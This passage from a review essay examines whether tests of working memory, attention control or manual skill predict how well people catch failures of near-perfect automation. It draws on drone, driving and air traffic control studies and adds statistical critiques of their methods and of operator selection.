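Real systems fail far less often than any of these. *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), whose authors were mostly at the US Naval Research Laboratory, came closer to real conditions. In it, 73 people monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes, and the automation made two errors, one miss and one false alarm.

The miss was correctly identified by 34% of the participants, compared with 67% for the false alarm. Misses therefore went unnoticed about twice as often as false alarms, a little less than in the 2019 experiment. With only 73 participants, the true rate behind the 34% could be anywhere from about 24% to 46%. A different miss, on another feed or at another moment, might also have been much easier or harder to see.

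Participants trusted the system more after failing to notice an error and less after noticing one. This makes sense, since a person who overlooks the only error has seen 40 minutes of apparently perfect work. It also makes trust harder to use as a predictor. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures, and more trusting people monitored less effectively. Trust may well make people check less, but missing errors also makes them more trusting, so researchers have to measure trust before the failure to separate the two effects.

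The eye-tracking results raise a similar problem. People who noticed the false alarm had a more complex scan pattern, which roughly means that their eyes moved around the screen less repetitively. The researchers measured this over the two minutes centred on the failure, so half of the period came after the error had appeared. A person who spots something odd will look back at it and compare it with other parts of the screen, so the complex scanning could be a result of noticing the false alarm rather than the cause. A system that warns operators before they miss something could use only the eye movements from before the failure.

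*Near-Perfect Automation* concludes that designers should reconsider what the operator is for in such systems and should "actively design for the given individual". It proposes collecting several measures of each operator in real time and using them to tailor assistance to that person.

The results support rethinking the operator's job much more strongly than designing for the individual. If two thirds of people overlook the only miss in 40 minutes, a system that depends on one person catching it is badly designed for almost any group of operators. Designing for the individual makes sense only if a given kind of help benefits some people more than others, or the same person more at some times than at others. The experiment could not show that because all 73 participants monitored the same kind of feeds.

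### Chance or a lasting difference?

If all 73 participants were equally good monitors, each with a 34% chance of noticing the miss, we would still expect 34% of them to notice it, because some would happen to look at the right place in time and most would not. The figure alone therefore doesn't show that those who noticed were better monitors than the rest.

A single event gives each person a score of either 1 or 0. If the average chance of noticing is p, the variance of those scores is p(1 − p), about .22 here, whether everyone has the same chance or people's chances differ enormously. Scores from one event therefore cannot show how much of the variance comes from differences between people and how much comes from luck.

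A second miss would begin to separate them. Suppose the same 73 people faced two equally hard misses, and noticing the first had no effect on noticing the second. The expected numbers depend on how much people differ.

| Chances of noticing a miss | Notice both | Notice one | Notice neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 34% chance | 8 | 33 | 32 |
| A third of people have a 70% chance, the rest 16% | 13 | 23 | 37 |
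| 34% of people always notice, the rest never do | 25 | 0 | 48 |

In each row, about 25 people notice the first miss and about 48 do not. The rows differ only in whether the same people notice the second miss.

The experiment did include a second event, the false alarm. Judging from the percentages, about 25 people identified the miss and 49 the false alarm, so between 1 and 25 people could have identified both. If identifying one were independent of identifying the other, about 17 people would be expected to identify both. A number close to 25 would suggest that the same people tend to catch both kinds of error, but it would not prove a lasting ability, because some people may have been more awake that afternoon or more willing to report anything suspicious.

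### Repeating a rare event

With enough events, researchers can estimate each person's chance of noticing. The correlation between two equally hard events equals the variance in people's true chances divided by p(1 − p). This correlation is .29 in the middle row of the table, so about ten events per person would give scores with a reliability of .80. If people's true chances typically differed by only ten percentage points, each person would need about 86 events.

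Frequent signals make such data easy to collect. In one early vigilance experiment, people who detected 92% of the signals in the first hour averaged 87% over the next three hours, while people who detected 70% at first caught fewer than half after that. The gap between the groups grew, whereas it should have shrunk if the first-hour difference had been luck.

Near-perfect automation fails too rarely for this. At one miss every 40 minutes, observing ten misses takes nearly seven hours of monitoring per person, and observing 86 takes about 57 hours. Researchers could save time by making the automation fail more often, but then they would be studying how people monitor unreliable automation, and someone who does that well may not be good at monitoring a system that seems never to fail.

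Failures also change how people respond to later ones. In the experiment by Thackray and Touchstone, a single failure made people respond faster to the next. And if people who notice a failure become warier while those who overlook it become more trusting, their chances of noticing the next one will differ even if they started out equal. Suppose everyone has a 34% chance of noticing the first failure, and the chance of noticing the second is 50% for those who noticed the first and 26% for those who did not. On average, 12 people would notice both, 25 would notice one and 36 would notice neither, which is almost the same as the middle row of the table, where people differed from the start.

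Two failures in one session therefore cannot establish a trait either. Researchers could tell everyone about each failure afterwards so that they all know the same thing, but this would also teach them to expect more failures. Researchers could instead put weeks between sessions, since wariness after a failure should fade by then but a lasting ability should still show. Bailey and Scerbo moved toward this design by studying how well people detected a single automation failure over three sessions.

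Instead of exposing each person to more failures, researchers can study more people. One failure per person can reveal lasting differences if everyone takes a test beforehand and the scores predict who notices. But with only one failure each, luck obscures most of the relation between scores and noticing. If people's true chances of noticing typically differ by ten percentage points, even a test that measured those chances perfectly would probably not reach statistical significance with 73 people. A more realistic test, correlated at .50 with the true chances, would need about 700 people to have a good chance of showing an effect.

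## Drone, cockpit and driving simulators: working memory or attention control?

In most simulator studies, researchers test people's working memory or attention, have them work with an imperfect automated aid for a session, and correlate the test scores with performance on the whole task rather than with detection of a single rare failure. Whole-task performance gives a steadier score for each person than one hit or miss would, but it mixes catching the aid's errors with everything else the task requires, so someone can run a drone mission well and still miss those errors.

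Around 2010, researchers studying why some people work better with automation mostly measured working memory capacity. Some of them now argue that attention control explains the difference, and that working memory tests predict performance only because they also measure attention control.

### Working memory in drone and air-defence tasks

*An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction* (Brady, Shermadou and colleagues, 2020), a report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, cites four simulator studies in which working memory predicted how well people performed with automation. The earliest was by de Visser, Shaw and colleagues in 2010. In tasks of this kind, an operator supervises several unmanned aircraft and receives messages over a network, some of them from an automated aid. Working memory would plausibly help because the operator has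 to remember where the enemy aircraft are while reading a message and deciding what to do.

In 2014, researchers modelled data from people who had supervised several drones in this way. Performance depended on the task load and the quality of the messages, and the size of both effects varied with a person's working memory capacity. The researchers compared three kinds of statistical model. Linear regression was reliable for conditions close to those in the experiment. A Gaussian process, which does not assume a straight-line relation and whose predictions become less certain further from the data, was better suited to conditions outside the experiment. A Bayesian network, which connects the variables by probabilities, can also estimate someone's working memory from their performance, so a system could in principle assess an operator's working memory without giving a test.

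If the effect of message quality depends on working memory, better messages help some people more than others, but that doesn't justify giving anyone worse messages.

McKendrick, Shaw and colleagues (2014), in *Team performance in networked supervisory control of unmanned air vehicles*, studied pairs of people in a simulated air-defence task. The partners wrote to each other in a chat window, which also showed advice from an aid. The researchers tested two levels of task load and three levels of aid reliability. Performance declined less under high load when the aid was reliable. The average of the two partners' spatial working memory (memory for where things are) predicted performance better than the other measures of a pair's working memory. Pairs also did better if they wrote more often about enemy locations and had more friendly exchanges, but worse if they used more words overall.

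McKendrick and colleagues suggest using spatial working memory to select operators and teams. Their result supports this for the task as a whole, but a pair's average score is a poor guide to which member will miss something. A high scorer and a low scorer can have the same average as two middling scorers, and the high scorer might or might not notice what the partner overlooks. The friendly exchanges could also result from good performance, since people who are doing well tend to be more cheerful.

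Saqer (2015), in *Mitigating Effects of Working Memory Constraints on Automation Use through Interface Redesign*, examined task performance and automation use separately. Participants took tests of working memory capacity, simple memory span and controlled attention, then did an air-defence task with varying workload and automated help. Test scores correlated with performance on the main task but did not predict how much participants used the automation. Automation use correlated only with the share of eye fixations that fell on the automation's message window.

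People with good working memory may therefore do better with automation because they are better at air defence. To show that working memory helps people handle the automation itself, researchers would have to find that working memory matters more with the aid than without it, or that high scorers reject more of the aid's bad advice.

Redesigning the interface for everyone can also fail, even when the redesign is based on a sensible reading of the data. Looking at the message window was correlated with using the automation, so Saqer then added a chime and a flicker for all users to draw their eyes to the window. People looked at it no more than before, and they used the automation less.

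### When the automation is wrong

Separating the cases where the automation is right from those where it is wrong gives a more direct answer. CATLAB's *Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust* (2016), from a Clemson University laboratory, describes the usual pattern, in which correct automation improves performance and incorrect automation worsens it, with greater harm as the automation takes over more of the task. For example, if an aid only displays the distances between targets, a person who receives a wrong figure still has to choose a target and may notice the error. If the aid recommends a target, the person can accept a wrong recommendation without thinking about distances.

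Researchers suspected that older adults depend too heavily on automation because their working memory has declined. An experiment published in *Ergonomics* in 2016 tested this. When the automation was correct, older adults performed better with higher degrees of it, as expected, and working memory made a difference only in this condition. When the automation was incorrect, they performed poorly whatever their working memory, and higher degrees of automation did them no more harm than lower ones.

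This weakens the case for using a working memory test to predict missed errors. If the aid had been right most of the time and researchers had looked only at overall performance, they would have found that working memory predicted performance with imperfect automation, but the correlation would have come entirely from cases with no error to catch.

The absence of extra harm calls for more caution. If people already do very badly when a low degree of automation fails, a higher degree cannot make them much worse, and their scores will show little benefit from good working memory. For example, if most participants got only 10% of these cases right under every condition, the scores would look unrelated to either the degree of automation or working memory, even if both would matter on an easier task. A task on which older adults catch about half of the failures would be a better test.

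A related experiment measured complacency in younger and older adults doing a targeting task. The automation either gave information or recommended a decision. The two age groups did not differ significantly in complacency. Working memory capacity did not predict complacency either, but both groups were more complacent with the automation that left them less to hold in memory.

### A second failure after the first

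Failures can also come in sequence. For example, the automation controlling the fuel may fail while a pilot is working out why a hydraulic pump has stopped. People tend to respond to the second failure more slowly because they are still absorbed in the first, a delay called cognitive lock-up. Earlier research had shown that the delay depends on time pressure and on the information the automation provides about the failures, but it also varied a great deal between people under the same conditions.

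*Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures* (Jipp, 2016) investigated how these reaction times vary. Eighty-five people monitored automated aircraft functions, and only some failures were followed by a second. Participants also took standardised tests of sustained attention and of working memory, which in this study included flexibility in switching between mental operations.

People reacted more slowly to the second failure than to the first. Those with better working memory and sustained attention had a small advantage on first failures and a larger one on later failures. This suggests that these abilities matter most when someone is already dealing with a problem, which agrees with the finding from the multitask flight simulations that monitoring is hard because of competing work.

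The growing advantage could have a simpler explanation, however. High scorers might always take 10% less time to respond. If low scorers take 3 seconds to respond to a first failure and 6 seconds to a second, high scorers would take 2.7 and 5.4 seconds. Their lead would double from 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, even though the proportional benefit stayed the same. Comparing the logarithms of the reaction times would show whether high scorers really suffer less lock-up.

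Jipp recommends considering both operator selection and training for those with less ability. The earlier findings about the information automation provides suggest a third option, making the second failure harder for everyone to overlook. The experiment measured how quickly people responded, not how many failures they missed. A delay of a few seconds is a miss only if the situation leaves less time than that.

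### What the studies add up to

Individual simulator studies are mostly small, and their results vary. Brady and colleagues therefore carried out a meta-analysis, averaging the correlations from many studies and giving larger samples more weight. They analyzed three outcomes separately. Performance with automation covers tasks in which people interacted with an automated system, so simply steering a drone by remote control did not count. Monitoring covers tasks such as vigilance tests, and multitasking covers tests of doing several things at once.

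| Ability | Performance with automation | Monitoring | Multitasking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | .43 | .31 | .27 |
| Attention control, as people rate their own | .33 | .28 | .16 |
| Fluid intelligence | no studies found | .40 | .42 |

(Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. Brady and colleagues twice call the monitoring results "multitasking" in their text, but the heading and the table both say monitoring.)

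In these studies, working memory correlates only slightly more strongly with monitoring than attention control does (.31 versus .28), explaining about 10% of the variance compared with 8%. The comparison also puts attention control at a disadvantage, because the studies measured it with questionnaires, while the working memory figures come mostly from tests of what people can do. A person who is easily distracted may not realise it, and someone with a quiet job may have had little occasion to find out.

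Fluid intelligence predicted monitoring better than either working memory or attention control did, so working memory tests may partly be measuring general mental ability. Brady and colleagues note that general ability is closely related to working memory and correlates at .40 or more with performance across ordinary jobs, after correction for measurement error. A correlation of .43 between working memory and performance with automation is therefore weak evidence that automated work needs working memory in particular.

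The highest correlation in the analysis, .52, was between spatial ability and performance with automation. This fits the result for spatial working memory in the air-defence pairs. But these simulators usually show a map with moving objects, so the correlation may reflect the display more than the automation. An operator who reads columns of pressures and temperatures might need a different ability.

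Personality was a weaker predictor. Conscientious people were better at monitoring (.19) but slightly worse at multitasking (−.07), and every study of multitasking found a negative relation. Brady and colleagues suggest that attention to detail slows people down when there is a lot to do. They cite a 2017 study by Lin in which conscientious people relied less on automation under high workload, were less accurate and missed more tasks. Many operators have to both monitor and multitask, so hiring for conscientiousness might improve performance in quiet periods but worsen it in busy ones.

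How people cope with stress predicted monitoring performance about as well as working memory did. People who coped by concentrating on the task performed better (a correlation of .34), and those who tried to avoid thinking about the stress performed worse (−.33). Brady and colleagues also report that people prone to boredom did better with automation (.31). They explain this by saying that such people find it hard to stay vigilant, which would make sense only if the correlation were negative. The positive sign is probably an error or a result of how some studies scored the questionnaire.

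None of the three outcomes isolates missed automation failures. Vigilance tests have rare signals but usually no automation, and performance with automation includes the work that went smoothly. Brady and colleagues also wanted to analyse complacency, but found too few studies with comparable measures. They could not test whether the correlations change with the automation's reliability, so a designer cannot tell from their analysis whether a correlation found with an aid that is 80% reliable applies to one that almost never fails.

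### The case for attention control

Pak, McLaughlin and Engle argue against working memory tests in *The Relevance of Attention Control, Not Working Memory, in Human Factors* (2023). A working memory test requires both storing items and controlling attention, so if scores correlate with performance in a simulator, a researcher cannot tell which of the two the simulator required. They think it is usually attention control, and recommend measuring that directly, with tests that take about three minutes each and may depend less on a person's culture. They report that attention control tests predict more of the variance in performance on complex tasks than working memory tests do.

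The argument goes back to a 1999 study by Engle and others, who gave people simple memory tests, which mostly require storage, and working memory tests, which also require attention. Working memory still predicted fluid intelligence after they controlled for simple memory, but simple memory no longer did once they controlled for working memory. The link between working memory and intelligence therefore seemed to come from whatever working memory tests measure beyond simple storage. In 2002, Conway and others found the same result while also controlling for processing speed.

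This argument works by elimination, but attention may not be the only thing left once storage is subtracted. Burgoyne and colleagues, who include Pak and Engle, acknowledge that most of these studies used working memory tests as a stand-in for attention instead of measuring it. They also describe a 2014 study in which Unsworth and others needed three abilities to explain the link fully: attention control, storage, and retrieval from longer-term memory. In Saqer's air-defence task, short-term memory unexpectedly predicted performance. Storage may matter more in a task with many positions and messages than in a reasoning test.

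The best interface design depends on why operators miss errors. If they forget an earlier reading, the display should keep it on the screen. If something else has captured their attention, another number could make matters worse, and the designer should remove distractions or mark where to look. Either explanation is compatible with a correlation between working memory scores and error detection.

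Pak later supervised two studies at Clemson, completed in 2023, that tested the argument on people using automated aids. One compared information automation, which collects and presents the facts, with decision automation, which recommends what to do. People with higher scores made more accurate decisions with information automation, but scores were unrelated to accuracy with decision automation. The reason was that decision automation gave disproportionate help to people with lower attention control. (The abstract attributes the correlation to working memory in one sentence and explains it by attention control in the next, though the study set out to examine attention control.)

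The larger gain for people with low attention control makes sense if high-level automation takes over the part of the work they find hardest. Textor (2020) starts from a similar idea in *The Effects of Increasing Degree of Unreliable Automation on Older Adults’ Performance*, that such automation can relieve operators of tasks that rely heavily on working memory. This difference in gains is a clear person-by-interface interaction, but it doesn't show a crossover, which would require people with high attention control to do worse with decision automation.

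Overall accuracy can also hide people's failure to catch an aid's errors. Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 cases. When it gives only information, people with low attention control decide correctly in 65 cases and people with high attention control in 80. When it makes recommendations, everyone accepts all of them, so both groups get 80 cases right. People with low attention control have gained 15 points and accuracy no longer depends on attention control, but nobody has caught any of the aid's 20 errors. To tell real help from over-reliance, researchers have to report results separately for the cases in which the aid was wrong, as the experiment with older adults did.

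The other Clemson study tested whether attention control helps predict performance once working memory is accounted for. It used hierarchical regression, which means predicting performance from one test, then adding a second to see whether the prediction improves. In most conditions, adding attention control to working memory significantly improved the prediction of decision accuracy.

That is encouraging for the theory, but a second test can improve a prediction without measuring a different ability. Suppose two tests measure exactly the same ability, each with a reliability of .70, and that this ability correlates at .50 with accuracy. One test would explain 17.5% of the variance in accuracy and both together would explain 20.6%, because averaging two noisy measures reduces the noise. To support the title claim "not working memory", researchers would also have to enter attention control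 first and find that working memory adds little to the prediction.

Results conflict on who benefits from automation. In an experiment on controlling several robots, people who rated their own attention control highly benefited as the level of automation rose, while those who rated it low did not. The measures may explain the conflict, since one study relied on self-ratings. The aids also differed, and a robot system that still needs a good deal of supervision could favour people who can divide their attention. Designers would give high automation to different people depending on which of the two studies they followed.

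Attention control could also affect monitoring through trust. *Paying Attention to Trust*, an exploratory study, found that attention control correlated with people's general readiness to trust automation and with negative attitudes towards robots. However, the complacency questionnaires showed that attitudes are an imperfect guide to behaviour. The study describes earlier results on working memory as mixed.

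### Is attention control one ability?

If attention control is a single ability, people who are good at ignoring a misleading word should also be good at ignoring distracting arrows or suppressing a reflexive glance. But in many studies, scores on such tests correlate only weakly. Some statistical analyses have found several abilities instead of one, and critics have concluded that there may be no general attention control to measure. If they are right, a three-minute test would be of little use for predicting performance on tasks that don't resemble it.

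Burgoyne and colleagues blame the older tests, many of which use differences between reaction times. These differences are so noisy that even closely related abilities can seem only weakly correlated, so researchers who wanted a null result could easily get one. The three new tests have an average internal consistency of .95 and an average test–retest reliability of .67. Their common factor correlates at .81 with a factor based on established tests of attention control.

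This answers the complaint about noise well, but it may let general speed affect the scores again. The old scores removed that effect by subtracting an easy condition from a hard one. The new tests don't use subtraction, so people who are simply fast will tend to score well. Burgoyne and colleagues did find a strong correlation between attention control and processing speed. They could fully account for differences in multitasking only when they included processing speed and fluid intelligence as well as attention control. Their figure of 75% for attention control alone therefore includes variance that it shares with other abilities.

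A psychologist at the University of Zurich has a more basic objection. Experiments have taught psychologists a lot about how attention works, but they still have no precise definition of attention control as a trait that varies between people. Explaining fluid intelligence by attention control would be progress if psychologists understood attention control better than fluid intelligence, but the critic believes they do not.

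An employer might reasonably ignore this dispute, because a short test that predicted missed errors would be useful whatever it measured. But a designer choosing between a memory aid and an attention cue needs to know why a particular person misses errors. For that purpose, a score that mixes attention, speed and reasoning has the same fault that Pak, McLaughlin and Engle found in working memory tests.

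### Taking over from a self-driving car

*Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) compared several abilities as possible predictors of how well people take over from an automated car. In the study, 118 people aged 20 to 60 rode in a simulated self-driving car while doing something else. They then had to take control and change lanes to avoid an obstacle, with faster cars approaching in the other lane. They succeeded if they hit neither the obstacle nor another vehicle. They also took tests of working memory, planning, flexibility, resistance to distraction, multiple-object tracking and hand-eye coordination.

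The best of several statistical models predicted the outcome correctly 70.79% of the time. The main predictors of success were spatial working memory, the ability to follow a moving target by hand, and annual mileage. Spatial working memory also predicted how well the air-defence pairs performed, and the meta-analysis found a strong result for spatial ability, which is a different measure. But changing lanes in traffic is again a spatial task.

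An accuracy of about 71% may be less impressive than it sounds. If 60% of the drivers had avoided a collision, predicting success for everybody would have been right 60% of the time without any tests. Picking the most accurate of several models also tends to overstate its accuracy, unless the researchers check it on drivers whose data did not help to build or choose it. Each driver made only one attempt, so who crashed must have depended a good deal on luck.

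The most surprising result was that people who scored higher on inhibitory control, the ability to suppress distractions and unwanted responses, were less likely to succeed. One of the two tests was the flanker task, in which people respond to a central symbol and ignore those beside it. Burgoyne and colleagues use a version of it to measure attention control. Low reliability could make a positive relation hard to see, but it would not normally make it negative.

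Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that these participants concentrated so hard on the other activity that they were less flexible when they had to drive. Attention control serves whatever goal a person has at the time, so someone who is good at ignoring distractions may also be good at ignoring the road while watching a film. The theory that Burgoyne and colleagues defend could accommodate this result because it includes the ability to disengage from information that is no longer relevant, but its proponents would have to specify in advance whether a given situation requires ignoring distractions or disengaging. Schnebelen and colleagues offered their explanation after the fact, but researchers could test it by giving only some drivers another activity. If the explanation is right, the disadvantage should disappear for drivers who are already watching the road.

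Taking over successfully also differs from monitoring because the car has already detected that it cannot continue when it alerts the driver to take control. The driver has to look up, work out where the other cars are and steer, but does not have to decide whether anything is wrong, and so sets no response criterion and cannot raise a false alarm. Skill in following a moving target with the hand is useful at that point, but it cannot help someone who has not noticed a problem.

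Many cars on the road give the driver the harder job of supervising adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, which together control speed and steering. The driver is supposed to keep paying attention and take over at once if the systems reach their limits. A lane-keeping system might follow a badly painted line toward a barrier without warning. The driver has to notice the drift while the car still appears to be driving normally, without grabbing the wheel every time it moves slightly within its lane. A driver with a good memory for positions and quick hands could pass the test used by Schnebelen and colleagues and still be looking at a phone during such a drift. To predict that kind of miss, researchers would have to let the car drift without a warning and record who intervenes, and how often the same people intervene when nothing is wrong.

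## Air traffic control: choosing people by test scores or by skill

If some people monitor better than others, an employer can assign them to monitoring instead of changing the display. Psychologists at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) select pilots and air traffic controllers. In *Future Ability Requirements for Human Operators in Aviation*, Hasse, Bruder and colleagues (2009) at DLR expected monitoring to become a key challenge as automation spread. They wanted selection tests that would distinguish people who monitor well from those who don't.

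Selecting people requires less evidence than personalising their displays. To select, an employer only has to know who does better with the display that everyone uses, whereas personalising requires knowing how much each person's performance differs between displays. But selection doesn't help the staff already in the control room, and it works only if there are more applicants than jobs. Air traffic control usually has plenty of applicants, and training them is expensive, so employers have good reason to test them first.

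### Attention tests for navy trainees

The US Navy loses many trainee controllers. Of the 3,447 students who took its air traffic control course between 2014 and 2022, only 41% passed without an academic setback (failing a test and repeating part of the course). In *Attention Control Measures Improve the Prediction of Performance in Navy Trainees*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2025) examined whether tests of attention control predict who struggles. They tested 490 trainees, of whom 119 were air traffic control students, 293 were student naval aviators (pilots) and 78 were student flight officers, who mainly navigate.

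Among the controllers, attention control explained 9.1% of the variance in the number of setbacks, corresponding to a correlation of .30. The Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), a test of mathematics and verbal ability that all enlisted recruits take, explained 5.2%. Both figures exclude the 1.3% that the two predictors shared.

The 9.1% figure for attention control is probably too high. All the tests together explained 15.6% of the variance among the 56 trainees with complete data. Burgoyne and colleagues appear to have subtracted the 6.5% that the AFQT explained in a larger group of 115. Among the 56, the AFQT explained 8.4%, which leaves about 7% for attention control. In a sample that small, adding three columns of random numbers would explain about another 5% on average, and the improvement from adding attention control was not statistically significant.

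Only one of the three attention tests, selective visual arrays, predicted setbacks, with a correlation of −.30. In this test, red and blue rectangles appear for a quarter of a second, and the person has to remember how the rectangles of one colour were tilted while ignoring the others. The antisaccade task, which requires almost no memory, had a correlation of .01 with setbacks. The selective visual arrays result could therefore reflect visual memory as much as attention, and it does little to settle the dispute over which of them matters in simulators.

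The attention tests did better at predicting who would fail the course, as about a quarter of the trainees did. Adding them to the AFQT produced a statistically significant improvement in the model and raised the share of correct predictions from 76.8% to 82.1%, or three more of the 56 trainees. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right about three quarters of the time.

The comparison also puts the AFQT at a disadvantage, because the Navy had already used it to choose these people. Their scores had a standard deviation of 11.6, compared with 29.2 among young Americans generally, and a test predicts less well among people with similar scores. After a statistical correction for this, the AFQT explained 31% of the variance in setbacks and attention control 23%, reversing their order. But the Navy will presumably keep the AFQT, so it mostly needs to know what attention tests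 add among recruits who have already passed it. In the corrected analysis, as before, they added about 7%, and the gain was not significant.

Among the student aviators, none of the attention tests significantly predicted performance. The highest correlation was .13, between the antisaccade task and flight grades. The aviators were by far the largest of the three groups, and the analysis had a 94% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point increase in the variance explained, so their null result deserves more weight than the positive result for controllers. For the flight officers, two attention tests correlated with grades in the first classroom phase (.34 and .26), but adding attention control to the Navy's academic rating did not significantly improve the prediction.

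Burgoyne and colleagues also hoped that attention tests would disadvantage fewer minority applicants than tests of school knowledge do. Among Navy personnel, 58% of white sailors have the scores to qualify for air traffic control, compared with 25% of African American sailors. White trainees outscored nonwhite trainees by 0.48 standard deviations on the AFQT. The gaps on selective visual arrays and the antisaccade task were small (0.15 and 0.19) and not significant, but on the third attention test, which requires people to keep watching one spot for up to 12 seconds, the gap was 0.75. Men also outscored women on the antisaccade task, by 0.42. With fewer than 50 people in each of the smaller groups, these gaps are rough estimates, but an employer could not assume that a test is fair because it measures attention. (Group differences can also create legal problems for employers.)

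These outcomes measure performance in training, not missed anomalies. A setback means someone failed a test on the course material, and the aviators' and flight officers' scores were grades for classroom work and flying. A trainee who learns procedures quickly may or may not notice when a conflict alert fails to appear. Attention control could matter either more or less for monitoring than for passing exams.

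### What a correlation of .30 means for people

If a test did correlate at .30 with monitoring performance, about 60% of its upper half and 40% of its lower half would be above average as monitors. For bell curves, the first figure comes from the formula

½ + arcsin(r)/π

The same formula implies that an employer who always hired the higher scorer of two candidates would choose the worse monitor four times in ten.

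A test score predicts one person's performance very loosely. An applicant who scores one standard deviation above the mean, better than 84% of people, is expected to perform only 0.3 standard deviations above the mean. Her actual performance has a 90% chance of falling between the 10th and 97th percentiles. For an applicant with no test score, that range would be the 5th to the 95th.

For an employer hiring many people, small advantages add up. Imagine again that people's true hit rates average 70% and typically differ from that by 10 percentage points. If test scores have a correlation of .30 with true hit rates, hiring the top half on the test would raise the average hit rate to about 72%, and hiring only the top tenth would raise it to 75%. With a correlation of .50, the figures would be 74% and 79%. So with a correlation of .30, an employer that turned away nine applicants out of ten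 would have staff who missed 25 errors in every 100 instead of 30. A better display that raised everyone's hit rate by five percentage points would achieve the same without turning anyone away.

The argument for selection is stronger when the employer counts the cost of failed training. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a 2014 estimate that raising the correlation between the Navy's tests and training success by .02 would prevent 15 failures per 1,000 trainee controllers. At $100,000 per trainee, that would save $1.5 million.

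Hiring only the top tenth of applicants on such a test would also leave most of the differences between operators in place. The variance in monitoring performance among those hired would still be more than 90% of the variance among all applicants, so some would still miss far more anomalies than others.

### Simulated work

In *Knowledge, attention, and psychomotor ability*, Mashburn, Burgoyne and colleagues (2024) used a computer task that simulated work by having people keep track of several ongoing jobs and complete them. In the first study, 474 young adults did the task online, along with three short tests of attention control and two tests of mainly acquired knowledge, one modelled on the AFQT. Attention control predicted task performance even after the researchers controlled for knowledge, but knowledge did not improve the prediction once they controlled for attention control.

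The second study tested 321 people in a laboratory, partly because people who take knowledge tests online can look up word meanings. This time, the AFQT and processing speed each improved predictions beyond attention control alone. A military test of psychomotor ability, which includes following a moving target by hand, added nothing. The laboratory result on knowledge is probably more trustworthy. It gives an employer a reason to add an attention test to its existing tests, but not to replace them.

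Test scores seem to predict performance much better in the laboratory than in the Navy. Burgoyne and colleagues report that in their earlier experiment with 171 civilians, the full military test battery, which includes the AFQT, accounted for 77% of the variance in multitasking. Among the trainee controllers, the AFQT explained 6.5% of the variance in setbacks. Part of the gap arises because nobody had preselected the civilians. The civilians also did a short, standard task, while trainees spend about 14 weeks on a course where illness, motivation and teaching quality can all affect the result.

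The simulated work deliberately does not resemble any particular job, so that experience in one occupation gives nobody an advantage. This helps researchers generalise about multitasking, but it may be a drawback for predicting missed errors, because the vigilance research suggests that a test works best when its signals and memory demands are like those of the job.

### Testing applicants on the work itself

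In *Validating ATCO Selection and Training*, Seemüller, Hasse and colleagues (2024) followed 603 trainees whom the German Aerospace Center (DLR) had recommended for air traffic controller training. All of them had first taken 11 tests of memory, attention (including vigilance), processing speed and spatial ability, and then two work samples, which are simplified versions of the job. In one, applicants guided several aircraft across a simulated radar screen while doing listening tasks, and an assessor coached them during or between attempts, much as an instructor would. In the other, they updated and ordered digital flight strips, the records controllers keep of each flight, while handling four kinds of task at once.

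The ability tests predicted performance in the initial training, which consists of classroom lessons and simulations. Memory and processing speed were most consistently related to this performance, ahead of attention. But the ability tests did not systematically predict performance in the later training with live traffic, or whether a trainee eventually qualified. The work samples predicted all three outcomes, as did the final interview, in which the selection board considered everything it knew about the applicant.

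These results favour testing skill in something close to the job, but they do not show that the ability tests were useless. DLR recommended only about 6% of applicants, and anyone who did badly on the ability tests never reached the training. As Seemüller and colleagues point out, the trainees may all have had enough memory and attention for the work, so that remaining differences no longer mattered. They also report which relations were significant, but not how strong they were. Their outcomes, like the Navy's, measure training success. The trainees were mostly learning to direct traffic themselves, which is a different job from supervising a machine that directs it.

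### Manual skill and automation failures

*Operator selection for human-automation teaming* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2024) addressed the question more directly by measuring what people did when automation failed. Participants first judged by hand whether pairs of aircraft were in conflict, by comparing when each would reach the point where their paths crossed. They then supervised a simulated air traffic control system that did some or all of the work of finding and resolving conflicts. When the system failed, people who had been better at detecting conflicts by hand intervened faster and more accurately.

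The likely reason is that someone supervising a conflict detector can notice a missed conflict only by recognising it themselves. Manual skill should therefore raise sensitivity, in signal detection terms, but it does not necessarily affect how often a person checks.

That may be why manual skill left much of the variance in intervention unexplained in the study by Griffiths and colleagues. Suppose that, when looking at a conflict the automation has missed, a skilled controller recognises it 90% of the time and a less skilled one 70%. If each looks at the right pair of aircraft in time in half of cases, they catch 45% and 35% of the conflicts, a gap half as large as a manual test would suggest. If the less skilled controller checks more diligently and looks in time in 80% of cases, he catches 56%, more than the skilled controller. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that researchers look for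 other cognitive skills behind supervision. In *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022), members of the same group instead examined momentary states such as fatigue and workload.

Manual skill is a more practical basis for choosing controllers than a general test of attention, because it is obviously relevant to the job and people can improve it with practice. An employer could train a controller who scores badly instead of rejecting them.

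But automation may erode the skill. *What to Automate* lists skill degradation among the common problems of keeping automation at a fixed level. A controller who detected conflicts well when she was hired may have done little of it by hand for ten years, and her old score would then no longer reflect her ability. Colleagues who joined after the automation arrived may never have developed the skill. The more reliable the automation is, the less practice controllers get at recognising its errors.

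Selection cannot prevent this, because even the best recruits would lose their skill. Whether selection would still help depends on how unevenly people lose skill. If everyone's manual hit rate fell by 15 percentage points, the best recruits would still be the best monitors. But if the most skilled people lost the most, the hiring test would gradually stop predicting who catches failures. To find out which happens, researchers would have to test the same controllers when hired and again after years of working with automation, planting failures in a simulator both times.

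In the meantime, an employer could schedule regular manual work for all its controllers to maintain their skills, and retest them. This would change every controller's job and sacrifice some of the efficiency that the automation was meant to provide. It would also give the employer up-to-date scores, which should predict performance better than scores from hiring.

### Tests of monitoring itself

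Another approach is to test applicants on monitoring directly. DLR developed a simulation for this, in which traffic flows through a simplified network. Hasse, Grasshoff and Bruder (2012), in *How to Measure Monitoring Performance of Pilots and Air Traffic Controllers*, tried it on 90 applicants aged 17 to 26, paying them €20 and assuring them that the result would not affect their applications. For five minutes, the applicants watched the automation control the traffic to learn its rules, while a camera recorded where they looked. For the next five minutes, they controlled the traffic themselves.

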